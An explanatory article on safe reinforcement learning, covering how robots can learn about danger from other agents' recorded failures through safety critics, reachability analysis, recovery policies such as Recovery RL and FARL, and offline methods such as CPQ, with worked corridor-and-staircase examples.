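# Learning danger from other agents' failures in reinforcement learning

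## What does it mean for one agent to learn danger from another's failures?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trying things and receiving a numerical score for the results. Engineers use it to train robots to walk, grasp and fly. The agent normally finds out that an action is dangerous by taking it, which is a problem when a mistake can break something or hurt someone. A growing set of methods lets an agent learn instead from the failures of an earlier robot, a simulated copy or another vehicle in the same fleet. The source agent is the one whose failures supply the data, and the receiving agent uses those data or a model trained on them.

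On 20 June 2024, a robot that carried documents around the city council building in Gumi, South Korea, rushed toward some stairs, fell about two metres and stopped working, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Silently Working Then Suddenly Rushing Down Stairs*. That article and Daily Sabah's *South Korea's first civic robot dies in 'suicide'* (2024) both reported that witnesses had seen the robot circling on one spot just before the fall. The first accounts gave no established cause. If a delivery robot that does use reinforcement learning fell down a similar staircase, a second robot could learn something from the fall, but what it should learn would depend on how alike the two robots are.

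### Why trial and error needs failures

At every step the agent observes a state, which for the delivery robot might include its position, its speed and what its cameras show. It then chooses an action, such as a wheel speed, according to its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The dynamics, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, describe how the state changes afterwards, including how far the robot slides when it brakes. The environment also returns a reward, perhaps +10 for a completed delivery and a small deduction for every second spent. Over many episodes, or runs from start to finish, the agent adjusts its policy to raise its expected total reward. Rewards often arrive late. If the robot turns toward the stairs, the penalty comes a second or two later, so the agent has to trace it back to the turn.

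A reinforcement learning agent isn't told the right action in advance. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argued that without prior knowledge, a model-free agent (one that learns from outcomes without building a predictive model of its world) will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or something similar. They tested agents on three Atari games and defined certain events as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Large penalties reduced the number, but the rate never seemed to reach zero. In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier while training on new experience. The agent therefore had to fail again from time to time to relearn the danger.

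Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) describe the resulting dilemma in *MESA*. The accuracy of an agent's risk estimate limits how safe it can be, and an accurate estimate requires many examples of unsafe behaviour. But each example the agent produces itself is a harm it was supposed to prevent.

The agent can instead learn from failures other than its own. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) lists possible sources of this earlier experience: simulation, a robot that moves slowly, practice with a person present, or existing records of incidents such as car accidents. Luo and colleagues add accident logs from previous robot deployments. Some of these sources involve little harm and others consist of real crashes, but in each case the agent starts its new job with evidence that it did not have to gather by failing there.

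### Why copying success is not enough

Imitation learning instead trains the robot on recordings of successful deliveries, without using failures. Saunders and colleagues expect this to give a much safer starting policy than random behaviour. They also note that any deviation from the human demonstrator can produce an unsafe action, and that later reinforcement learning can reintroduce catastrophic behaviour. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, make a related criticism of vision-language-action models, which learn by imitation to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models propose actions without representing the consequences, and they have no mechanism for declining to act.

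Suppose a robot learns from a hundred recorded deliveries that all pass one metre from a staircase. It can't learn from these recordings whether danger begins 90 centimetres from the top step or 10. If it drifts off the demonstrated path, it enters an area its training data don't cover.

More successes do not fix this. Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a delivery robot ran a red light in Tallinn and collided with a city bus; the driver braked hard, and up to nine passengers were injured. Starship Technologies, the robot's maker, said its robots had crossed that junction successfully more than 4,000 times. If we treat those crossings as independent trials, 4,000 without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly one in 1,300. And none of the 4,000 provides a record of the moments before a collision,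 which is what another robot would most need.

### Failures, near misses and states that are already lost

A failure is an outcome defined in advance as unacceptable, such as a collision, a fall, or a dropped object. Papers often call this a "constraint violation". Formally, it can be as simple as an indicator $\mathcal{I}(s)$ that equals 1 in a failed state and 0 elsewhere. Srinivasan and colleagues choose this form because people can easily tell that a robot has fallen, but the conditions that lead to a fall are hard to specify beforehand. The agent has to learn those conditions from the data.

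Failure states are therefore only some of the dangerous states. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, the states that satisfy every constraint now, from the feasible set, the states from which the agent's policy will keep satisfying them. For example, a robot that moves at speed $v$ and brakes with deceleration $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. At 1 metre per second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that is half a metre. If the robot is heading for stairs 30 centimetres away at this speed, it has not failed yet, but braking can no longer prevent the fall. At 80 centimetres the outcome still depends on the policy, because the robot can stop in time if it brakes now but not if it waits half a second.

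A near miss is an event that came close to failure but that the agent, a person or luck averted. Saunders and colleagues collected near misses deliberately. For about four and a half hours, a person watched an agent play and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. The system stored the state, the proposed action and a yes-or-no label for whether the person had stepped in. Such data are attractive because no agent has to fail to produce them, but the label records a judgement about what would have happened. Saunders and colleagues kept that judgement easy by studying only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which a last-moment correction can prevent. In other cases, the decisive mistake comes hundreds of video frames earlier, and an overseer who reacts to the final moment would label the wrong action or step in too late.

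### The constrained decision problem

With failure defined, the aim is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping failure rare. In the version used by *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), among others, the agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(\mathcal{I}(s_t)=1 \text{ for some } t \le T\big) \le \delta .$$

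The first part is the expected total reward over an episode of $T$ steps, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The second part caps the probability of failing at any point in the episode at $\delta$. People choose $\delta$, and they have to balance the risk of failure against the reward the agent can earn. For example, a robot that never leaves its charging dock meets any limit on falls but makes no deliveries.

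Many papers use a different constraint. They attach a cost to each unsafe step and require the expected total cost of an episode to stay below a limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the two constraints are not equivalent. Suppose one policy scrapes a wall for 50 steps in 1% of deliveries, and another scrapes it for a single step in 50% of deliveries. With a cost of 1 per step, both average 0.5 per delivery, but the second fails 50 times as often. The difference disappears if the first failure ends the episode and costs are not discounted, because the total cost is then either 0 or 1. Anyone who compares reported safety figures has to check which quantity the researchers limited.

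Srinivasan and colleagues want the limit to hold throughout training on the new task, and Saunders and colleagues are stricter, allowing no catastrophic action at all. An agent that knows nothing about stairs can meet such a standard in its first episodes only by luck. Mestres and colleagues show that, under their method's assumptions, violations stay within a calculable bound during training, with high probability, if the initial policy is already safe. If it is unsafe, the violation shrinks toward that bound as training goes on. A safe initial policy requires prior knowledge, and other agents' failures are one possible source.

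### Four differences between the robot that fell and the robot that learns

Two otherwise identical robots may follow different policies. In the earlier example of the robot 80 centimetres from the edge, if the source agent habitually raced on, its data make that position look deadly, and a receiving agent that brakes promptly will avoid a usable corridor. Srinivasan and colleagues describe this pessimism in data that include an early, random policy, where even a cautious action can look unsafe because reckless ones followed it. The opposite mismatch is worse, because data from a careful source agent make the same position look harmless, and a less careful receiving agent then goes over the edge. This is a false negative, meaning the danger model classifies a dangerous action as safe.

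When the task changes, the stairs and the physics stay the same, and a fall still counts as a failure. Suppose the first robot made deliveries along one corridor, and the second has to use a lift on the landing beside the staircase. The new reward leads the second robot to places the first rarely visited, so the question is whether the data cover the states it will encounter and the actions it will take there.

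Different dynamics change which behaviour is dangerous. If worn brakes halve the robot's deceleration, its stopping distance doubles from half a metre to a metre, and a warning at 80 centimetres comes too late. Luo and colleagues, who mention worn joints and falling battery voltage, note that the same states still count as failures, but the behaviour that leads to them may be very different. Often the robot cannot observe the change directly. The corridor looks the same, so the robot has to infer from its own movements that it now needs more distance to stop.

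The largest difference is embodiment, which Zhong and colleagues describe by a robot's joints and links, its geometry, the limits of its motors and brakes, and its physical abilities, including stopping distance and maximum step height. Every staircase is a hazard for a small wheeled robot. A legged robot that can step higher than each stair may be able to use the same staircase as a route, so a rule to keep away from stairs would restrict it needlessly. The first robot's experience can also fail to reveal a hazard. For example, a tall, top-heavy robot could tip over on a door sill that the wheeled robot crossed every day.

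A new body usually brings new dynamics too, so these two differences overlap. The practical distinction is whether the agents share the same set of states and actions. Luo and colleagues could assume that theirs did, but wheeled and legged robots do not, because a recorded wheel speed has no direct counterpart in a leg. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) suggests that general lessons, such as avoiding people, may carry over more readily than physical limits, which engineers must work out again for each robot. Researchers disagree about how much to share. Zhong and colleagues share learned prediction across robots but insist on a separate set of hard limits for each one, while *CrossSafe* (2026) trains a single danger model that takes the body as an input and can assign different safety values to different robots.

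### What the first robot can pass on

A raw episode is the most complete record of a failure that one agent can pass to another. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its learner on a fixed collection of these episodes, each a sequence of states, actions, rewards and costs produced by another policy. Raw episodes are the most flexible form to share because engineers can rescore the same fall for a new task or under a stricter definition of failure. But they don't include the cause of the failure. A log of a robot that circles and then rushes at the stairs could fit a broken sensor, a wrong map or a bad policy, and each would call for a different lesson.

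Danger labels add to the record a judgement that a state was a failure or that a person blocked an action. The receiving agent then does not have to discover which parts of the record matter, but the labels contain any mistakes the labeller made.

Agents can also receive changed behaviour without the evidence behind it, either as an updated policy or as a rule that engineers write by hand. In March 2026 a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter after three of its sensors failed at once. The company's chief executive said it then updated its software to slow its robots near bus shelters (GRASP Lab, *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, 2026). A fix like this can reach a whole fleet quickly, but it applies only as broadly as its writers made it, so a rule about bus shelters gives no protection from a glass door.

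A trained danger model sits between the evidence and the finished behaviour. Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier on their overseer's decisions and could then use it to block actions by a different agent. A safety critic goes further, scoring how dangerous an action is by the later failures that may follow it. The receiving agent can consult such a model before it acts and still learn its own way of doing the job. But the score for turning left 80 centimetres from the stairs depends on the first robot's brakes and habits, which can't be inferred from the score alone.

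## How does a safety critic turn recorded failures into warnings?

A recording of a fall labels as a failure only the moment when the robot has already gone over the edge, which is too late for a warning to be useful. A safety critic propagates that label back to the states and actions before the fall, much as ordinary reinforcement learning traces a late reward to the decision that led to it.

### Deriving the score

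Let $\tau$ be the number of steps until the first failure. It is 0 if the robot has already failed and infinite if it never will. The danger of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and following policy $\pi$ from then on, is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\big].$$

Engineers can set the discount factor $\gamma$ separately from the one for rewards. A failure now scores 1, a failure certain to occur on the next step scores $\gamma$, one certain to occur in two steps scores $\gamma^2$, and no failure scores 0. The formula averages over possible outcomes because both the dynamics and the policy can be random.

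There are two cases. If $s$ is a failure, the score is 1 and nothing that happens later matters. If it isn't, the failure is one step further away from $s$ than from the next state $s'$, so the score is $\gamma$ times the average score there. With the failure indicator $\mathcal{I}(s)$, one line covers both cases:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathcal{I}(s) + \big(1-\mathcal{I}(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big].$$

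This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the value of the next state. The factor $1-\mathcal{I}(s)$ removes the future term once the robot has failed. Without it, a robot lying at the bottom of the stairs would collect a new penalty at every step, and the score could rise above 1. The average is over next states $s'$, which the dynamics determine, and next actions $a'$, which the policy chooses. Srinivasan and colleagues used this equation in their method SQRL, and *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adopted it.

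With $\gamma = 1$, the score is the probability of ever failing. With a smaller $\gamma$, the score also depends on how soon the failure comes. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain fall in two steps and a 90% chance of falling on the next step both score 0.81. The discount also limits how far ahead the critic can warn. If the agent rejects actions that score above 0.2, it will reject an action that leads to certain failure in 15 steps, but not one that leads to it in 16.

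Thananjeyan and colleagues chose much shorter horizons, with discounts between 0.5 and 0.85. In their maze task, the discount was 0.5 and the threshold was 0.15, so an exact critic would flag a collision two steps ahead but not one three steps ahead. They found that a higher discount gives earlier warnings, but too high a discount spreads the predicted risk over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

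### Fitting the score to a recording

The robot can't compute the average directly, because it doesn't know the dynamics. It has a log of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and a failure label. Engineers represent the critic by a neural network $\hat{Q}$ and, for each transition, calculate a target

$$y = \mathcal{I}(s) + \big(1-\mathcal{I}(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a').$$

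They then adjust the network to reduce the squared error $(\hat{Q}(s,a)-y)^2$. Here $\bar{Q}$ is a delayed copy of the network, which keeps the target from changing abruptly with every adjustment.

Suppose a corridor runs from position $s_1$ to position $s_2$ and then to a drop, and the log contains one robot that walked forward from $s_1$ into the drop. All scores start at 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The first pass through the log changes only the score at the drop, which rises to 1 because the drop is labelled as a failure. On the second pass, the score for "forward" at $s_2$ rises to 0.9, because the drop comes next. On the third, the score for "forward" at $s_1$ rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Real training is less orderly, because the network updates on random batches and generalises between similar states, but the warning still spreads backwards from the failure.

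Errors also propagate backwards, because an underestimate at $s_2$ becomes part of the target at $s_1$. Thananjeyan and colleagues guarded against this by training two copies of the critic and using the higher score.

### Whose next action?

The target contains $a'$, the action taken in the next state. This could be either the source agent's action recorded in the log or the action the receiving agent would take there.

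In the corridor, suppose that turning back at $s_2$ always leads to safety and so scores 0. "Forward" at $s_2$ scores 0.9 whatever the agent's habits, because the fall follows immediately. At $s_1$ the habits matter. If the source agent always walks on, the score is 0.81. If the policy turns back at $s_2$ four times in five,

$$Q(s_1,\text{forward}) = 0.9\,\big(0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0\big) = 0.162.$$

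A threshold of 0.2 blocks the first and allows the second. Both scores are correct for the same corridor and drop. They differ only because each is based on a different agent's assumed later behaviour.

The 0.81 score would needlessly keep a careful receiving agent out of the corridor. In the reverse mismatch, a reckless agent with the 0.162 critic may pass $s_1$, but if it checks again at $s_2$, it gets a score of 0.9 and can still turn round. This mismatch becomes dangerous when the second check comes too late, for example because the robot is moving too fast to stop when it reaches $s_2$.

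The check also changes the agent's later behaviour. If the agent applies the 0.2 threshold at every step, it never walks on at $s_2$, and the true score of entering the corridor falls from 0.162 to 0. Data from reckless behaviour would therefore make the critic too pessimistic, so Srinivasan and colleagues train it on fresh episodes from the policy as the critic constrains it. Thananjeyan and colleagues do something similar once the robot starts its new task. During pretraining on someone else's failures, though, the recorded behaviour may be very unlike that of the agent that will use the scores.

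### Could any policy still avoid the drop?

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, removes the policy from the score. Engineers use it to compute whether any choice of actions from a given state could still avoid failure. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, give a discounted Bellman equation for it. With a yes-or-no failure label it becomes

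$$V(s) = \max\big\{\mathcal{I}(s),\; \gamma \min_{a} V(s')\big\}.$$

The maximum keeps the score at 1 in a failed state. The minimum selects the safest available action, whereas the safety critic averages over the actions a particular policy would take.

In the corridor, $V(\text{drop}) = 1$. At $s_2$ the robot can go forward, which leads to a score of 1, or turn back, which leads to 0, so $V(s_2) = 0$. "Forward" then scores 0 at $s_1$ and 0.9 at $s_2$, so entering the corridor is harmless and the danger starts with the last step. If the robot were moving too fast to turn at $s_2$, it could only go forward there, and "forward" at $s_1$ would score 0.81 for every policy.

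A policy's feasible set contains the states from which it never fails. Ganai and colleagues combine the feasible sets of all policies into a largest feasible set. For a robot that always walks on, neither $s_1$ nor $s_2$ is feasible, although both belong to the largest set. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) state in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that one policy's safe set also always lies inside the maximal safe set when an adversary may disturb the robot. An exact critic for one policy can therefore rate a state as dangerous even though a better policy could avoid failure from it, but it can't give a score of zero to a state from which every policy fails.

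The discount ensures that the equation has only the correct solution. Suppose we assign a score of 1 to every state, including those far from the drop. Every state's neighbours then score 1, so without the discount the equation holds everywhere, and even safe states are scored as certain to end in failure. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation gives a safe state a score of 0.9, which contradicts the assumed 1.

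Engineers traditionally computed reachability on a grid of states, which grows very quickly as variables are added. With 100 grid values for each variable, six variables give a trillion cells, and Ganai and colleagues report that the grid approach was practical only up to about six. *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) gave a discounted equation that made it possible to learn reachability values from experience. Ganai and colleagues report a result with 18 state variables on a simulated running robot.

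The discount can distort the answer when engineers replace the yes-or-no label with a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. In the form that Rao and colleagues use, high values mean safe and negative values mean failure. Without randomness or disturbances, the corresponding equation is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\big\{g(s),\; \max_{a} V(s')\big\},$$

where $g(s)$ is the current margin. Suppose a robot is half a metre clear of a wall, but even its best action leads to a state worth −0.05. At $\gamma = 0.9$ its value is $0.05 - 0.045 = 0.005$, so a robot that can't avoid the wall counts as safe. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the value is about −0.045, and the error disappears.

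*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) accepts the discounted approximation because it approaches the exact equation as $\gamma$ nears 1. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the discount as ad hoc, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted equation that keeps the original meaning. The discount causes less trouble with a yes-or-no label and predictable dynamics, because the score is still above 0 exactly when failure is unavoidable. But a warning threshold above 0 will still miss failures that are far enough away.

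When the dynamics are random, designers must also choose whether to score an action by its probability of failure or by its worst possible outcome. Suppose the robot slips over the edge in one of every ten attempts to turn at $s_2$. The lowest achievable probability of falling is then 10%, which gives "forward" at $s_1$ a discounted score of $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$. Traditional reachability analysis assumes the worst disturbance, so it treats the slip as certain and returns 0.81. Ganai and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case analysis can be too conservative.

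Reachability is attractive for a robot learning from another agent's failures because the score doesn't depend on the source agent's bad habits. It still depends on the source agent's brakes, which determine which escapes are possible. The data also have to show that an escape exists. If every source agent walked on at $s_2$, no recording shows what happens to a robot that turns back, so the network has to extrapolate. Because the equation takes the minimum over actions, it tends to select estimates that understate the danger, which can produce a false negative that no recorded failure contradicts.

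### Masking, penalising and switching

Srinivasan and colleagues use the danger score to mask actions. They set the probability of every action that scores above the threshold to zero and rescale the rest. At $s_2$, a policy that walks on one time in five would instead turn back every time. When actions are continuous, such as wheel speeds, the agent can keep sampling actions from its policy until one scores low enough. If none does, masking leaves the agent with no action to take. Failure may already be unavoidable from that state, or the critic may be overestimating the danger.

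Engineers can also build the score into training as a penalty. The agent then minimises

$$L(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \epsilon\big),$$

where $L$ is the usual training loss for the task and $\epsilon$ is the risk limit. The weight $\lambda$ grows while the average score exceeds the limit and shrinks when it falls below. This teaches the policy to prefer safer actions but blocks none of them, so the robot can still walk off the edge while $\lambda$ is catching up. Srinivasan and colleagues use the penalty together with masking.

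Recovery RL keeps two policies. The task policy pursues the reward, and the recovery policy tries to lower the danger score. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the robot executes it if

$$Q(s,a_{\text{task}}) \le \epsilon.$$

Otherwise it executes the recovery policy's action. Near the stairs, for instance, the task policy might propose driving forward, and the recovery policy would reverse.

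If the log records reversing as the robot's action, the task policy cannot learn what its own proposal led to, and it may keep proposing the same thing. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the transition, storing the proposed action with the outcome of the recovery action. In the relabelled data, driving toward the stairs results in moving away from them. Without relabelling, their agent rarely completed its task.

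Rao and colleagues object that such switches act only near the boundary of the safe region, and that control becomes jittery when the task policy keeps driving the agent toward that boundary. They instead combine reward and safety in a single value function, and report near-zero violations in simulated control tasks. Those figures come from tests after training, so they don't measure how often the agent failed during training.

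### Recovery RL: 2020

Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the critic recorded violations before the robot began learning its task. The recordings didn't have to show the task done well. In the navigation tasks and the physical experiment, a simple program placed the agent at various positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the two object-extraction tasks, a controller guided a simulated gripper toward a red block and added random noise once it was close, to make blocks more likely to topple.

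| Task | Recorded transitions | Transitions with a violation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Image Maze | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 |
| Physical obstacle avoidance | 6,000 | 649 |

The first six tasks were simulated, and the researchers ran every method ten times on each task. They compared Recovery RL with an agent that ignored constraints and with five earlier safe-learning methods, which used penalties, masking or both. They scored each method by dividing its task successes by its constraint violations, after adding 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation.

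The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot adapted for research. The robot had to use camera images to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was 3 times that of the next best method, but in this test the researchers compared it only with the unconstrained agent and one penalty method, with three runs each. In an earlier preprint, Thananjeyan and colleagues reported gains of 2 to 80 times in simulation, from three runs per method, and 12 times on a different physical task.

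A threefold gain in these ratios can come from fewer violations, more successes or both, so a higher ratio does not always mean fewer failures. When violations are rare, a few more can also change the ratio a lot. For example, with 99 successes, the ratio is 100 if there are no violations and 20 if there are four.

The comparison is also a weak test of the recorded failures' value, because four of the five earlier methods used the same pretrained critic. It mainly measures the benefit of a separate recovery policy. An experiment on Object Extraction tests the recordings better. Recovery RL performed much worse when the researchers removed pretraining, but its performance fell much less when they kept pretraining and stopped updating the critic and recovery policy during the task. The agent also did well with only 1,000 of the 20,000 recorded transitions, which would include about 18 violations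 if the proportion stayed the same.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. If it was, the critic had detected the danger, but either too late or when the robot couldn't escape. The recovery policy was in control for at least 95% of violations in the ordinary Object Extraction task, but for none on the physical robot. The physical robot's critic had rated all of the violating actions safe, despite 649 recorded examples of violations on the same machine. The researchers concluded that the critic's quality was the bottleneck there, which suggests that danger models shouldn't be judged by simulation alone.

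### FARL: January 2026

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) apply the same division of labour to a robot arm that can already do its task moderately well and improves with practice. They want to prevent failures that a person would have to fix, such as a broken object or a ball that has rolled out of reach. Their system, FARL, starts with demonstrations of the task, recoveries from near-failure, and failures.

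FARL mainly changes the critic. It uses the task and failure demonstrations to train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. Before the arm moves, the world model simulates a few future steps, with the current task policy choosing the actions, and adds up the discounted failures it predicts. If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

Simulating outcomes with a world model partly answers the question of whose behaviour the score assumes. In the corridor, a model that had learned the effects of both walking on and turning back could simulate either policy and score each one separately, without new recordings. It still needs evidence about both actions, and it can't detect a failure beyond the last simulated step.

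Li and colleagues first tested FARL on FailureBench, their set of four simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to push a puck without losing it over a boundary, hit a ball into a goal within a boundary, move a fragile object around a wall, or push an object past a vase. Each task came with 20 task demonstrations, 120 recovery demonstrations and 20,000 to 200,000 transitions from failing episodes. The researchers produced the failures by adding noise to the pretrained policy, so that the recordings would resemble the mistakes the policy was likely to make in practice.

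Over a million steps of practice, FARL had on average 43.6% fewer failed episodes than Uni-O4, the training method it builds on, which lacks the failure-avoidance parts. Replacing FARL's world model with Recovery RL's critic raised average failures in all four tasks. The largest increase was in the ball task, from 879 failed episodes to 1,687, while the difference in the vase task was well within the variation between runs. The full system still failed between about 880 and 3,390 times per task.

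For the physical tests, Li and colleagues used a Franka Emika Panda arm and three tasks: pushing a supposedly fragile object around a wall, pushing an object while a person moved an obstacle, and kicking a ball across uneven turf without sending it out of bounds. A person steered the arm by remote control to record 40 to 80 trajectories for the three kinds of demonstration, which took 30 to 60 minutes per task. Li and colleagues then trained FARL and Uni-O4 for 50 episodes each on every task. They report that FARL reduced failures requiring intervention by 73.1% on average and raised performance by 11.3%.

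The 73.1% reduction in the physical comparison is in the number of failing state–action pairs. One long contact with a wall could count several times, so calls for help may not have fallen by the same percentage.

The 11.3% matches FARL's average improvement over its own starting point: 3.9% on the wall task, 19.6% with the moving obstacle and 10.4% on the ball task. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 improved by about 15%, from lower starting scores. In the final comparison, FARL earned 1.5% less reward than Uni-O4 on the wall task, 24.7% more with the moving obstacle and 3.7% more with the ball. Returns varied widely in the last two tasks. The results support the claim that FARL avoided failures without an obvious loss of performance, but they are weak evidence that it learns the task better.

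Li and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect better learning: each time the recovery policy replaces a risky action, it keeps a bad example out of the task policy's training. Their argument assumes that the recovery policy is usually safe and that safe actions bring more reward than risky ones. The second assumption is plausible when a collision ruins the task, but less so for a delivery robot whose fastest route runs along the top of the stairs.

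FARL's physical demonstrations were also close to ideal for the robot that received them. The operator guided the same arm into failures it was likely to encounter in the same tasks, so the source and receiving agents shared a body, a workspace and a definition of failure. Li and colleagues leave training failure models across many tasks and bodies to future work, and CrossSafe takes up that problem.

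## What can an agent learn from a fixed dataset of crashes and failed episodes?

Recovery RL and FARL used recorded failures to prepare a robot that then kept practising, which could correct some of its critic's mistakes. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy entirely from a fixed record of past behaviour, called an offline dataset, and doesn't act until deployment. This suits jobs where every trial is dangerous or expensive, but if the dataset leaves out an action, the agent can't try it to find out what happens.

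### What the record leaves out

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 deliveries past the top of a staircase. In 990 of them the robot drives straight on, and in ten it turns toward the stairs and falls. No robot reverses there, so a safety critic can score the danger of reversing only by extrapolating from the other actions. The robot loses a useful escape if that score is too high, and it may reverse into whatever is behind it if the score is too low. As with the reachability scores, training tends to favour actions whose danger the network underestimates, so a score that is too low is more likely to matter.

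Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, use a number $C$ to express how well a dataset covers a policy:

$$\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mu}(s,a)} \le C .$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the new policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $d^{\mu}(s,a)$ is how often the source agents did. The part of their bound on the critic's error that comes from imperfect data grows with $\sqrt{C}$. If the source robots spent 0.1% of their time reversing near stairs and the new policy spends 10%, $C$ is at least 100, and that part of the bound is at least ten times as large as it would be if the frequencies matched. If no source robot ever reversed there but the new policy does, no finite $C$ exists and the bound gives no guarantee.

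### Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions

Safe offline methods typically respond by treating unfamiliar actions as dangerous. One widely used example is CPQ, short for constraints penalized Q-learning. As Chen and colleagues describe it, a separate network generates actions unlike those in the record, and the cost critic then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q_c(s,a)-y)^2\big]\;-\;\psi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

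The first term is the ordinary critic loss, with a running total of costs in place of the yes-or-no failure label. Because the second term is subtracted, training can lower the loss by raising the estimated cost of generated actions. If an action appeared equally often in both terms, the best estimate would be $y+\psi/2$, modestly above the target $y$. Nothing limits the estimate for an action that appears only in the second term, except the network's tendency to give similar outputs for similar actions. When CPQ learns which actions bring reward, it ignores every action whose estimated cost is over the limit. The delivery robot would therefore never reverse near the stairs, even with an empty corridor behind it.

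*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) tested CPQ on eight simulated tasks from DSRL, a public benchmark of datasets for safe reinforcement learning. DSRL counts a cost for each unsafe step, such as breaking a speed limit or leaving a safe area. On a task in which a four-legged robot is supposed to run in circles, CPQ incurred no cost but earned no reward. It exceeded the cost limit on three other tasks. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions can evidently prevent an agent from doing its task, and it doesn't always keep the agent safe.

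The caution can also persist after offline training. Chen and colleagues continued training a CPQ agent in a simulator. Its costs stayed far below the limit, but its reward hardly improved, and it did worse than an agent trained from scratch. They attribute this to two combined errors. The penalty makes the agent overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions, and because most recorded steps have zero cost, it underestimates the cost of familiar ones. The agent therefore stays close to the recorded behaviour.

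Their remedy, part of a system called Marvel, is to retrain the critics on the same dataset without the penalty before practice begins. Marvel found a much better policy within the cost limit after only a few rounds of practice, but the retrained critics tended to be too optimistic about unfamiliar actions. Chen and colleagues welcome this optimism because it encourages exploration. Near a real staircase, however, it could cause the false negatives that the penalty is meant to prevent.

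### When one step in five thousand is dangerous

Mostly safe data cause a further problem, called class imbalance. Suppose a log contains a million steps, of which 200 are dangerous. A model that labels every step safe is 99.98% accurate but misses every danger. Training does little to correct this. If the network learns from random batches of 256 steps, about 95% of the batches contain no dangerous step.

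Accuracy is therefore the wrong measure, and engineers count missed dangers and false alarms separately. A second model that catches 190 of the 200 dangerous steps and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones is far more useful than the first, although its accuracy is only 99%. But it also raises 9,998 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct. A robot that stopped at every warning would stop about once every hundred steps.

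A common remedy is reweighting, which makes each mistake on a dangerous step count more. With a weight of 4,999, the 200 dangerous steps have as much total influence as the 999,800 safe ones, and always answering "safe" no longer looks like a good strategy. The price is that the output stops being a probability. If the true chance of danger is $p$ and the weight is $w$, a well-fitted model returns

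$$\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

A true risk of 1% then appears as 98%. If engineers blocked every action that scored above 20%, they would block actions with a true risk as low as one in 20,000, so they have to convert the scores back before setting a limit. Reweighting also adds no new information. If the 200 steps come from ten falls, the network learns more from those ten falls but still has no example of any other kind of fall.

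Recovery RL adds examples of failure by collecting them on purpose. Where that would be too dangerous, engineers can instead change how much each recorded episode counts in training. The simplest way is to give every unsafe episode a weight of zero.

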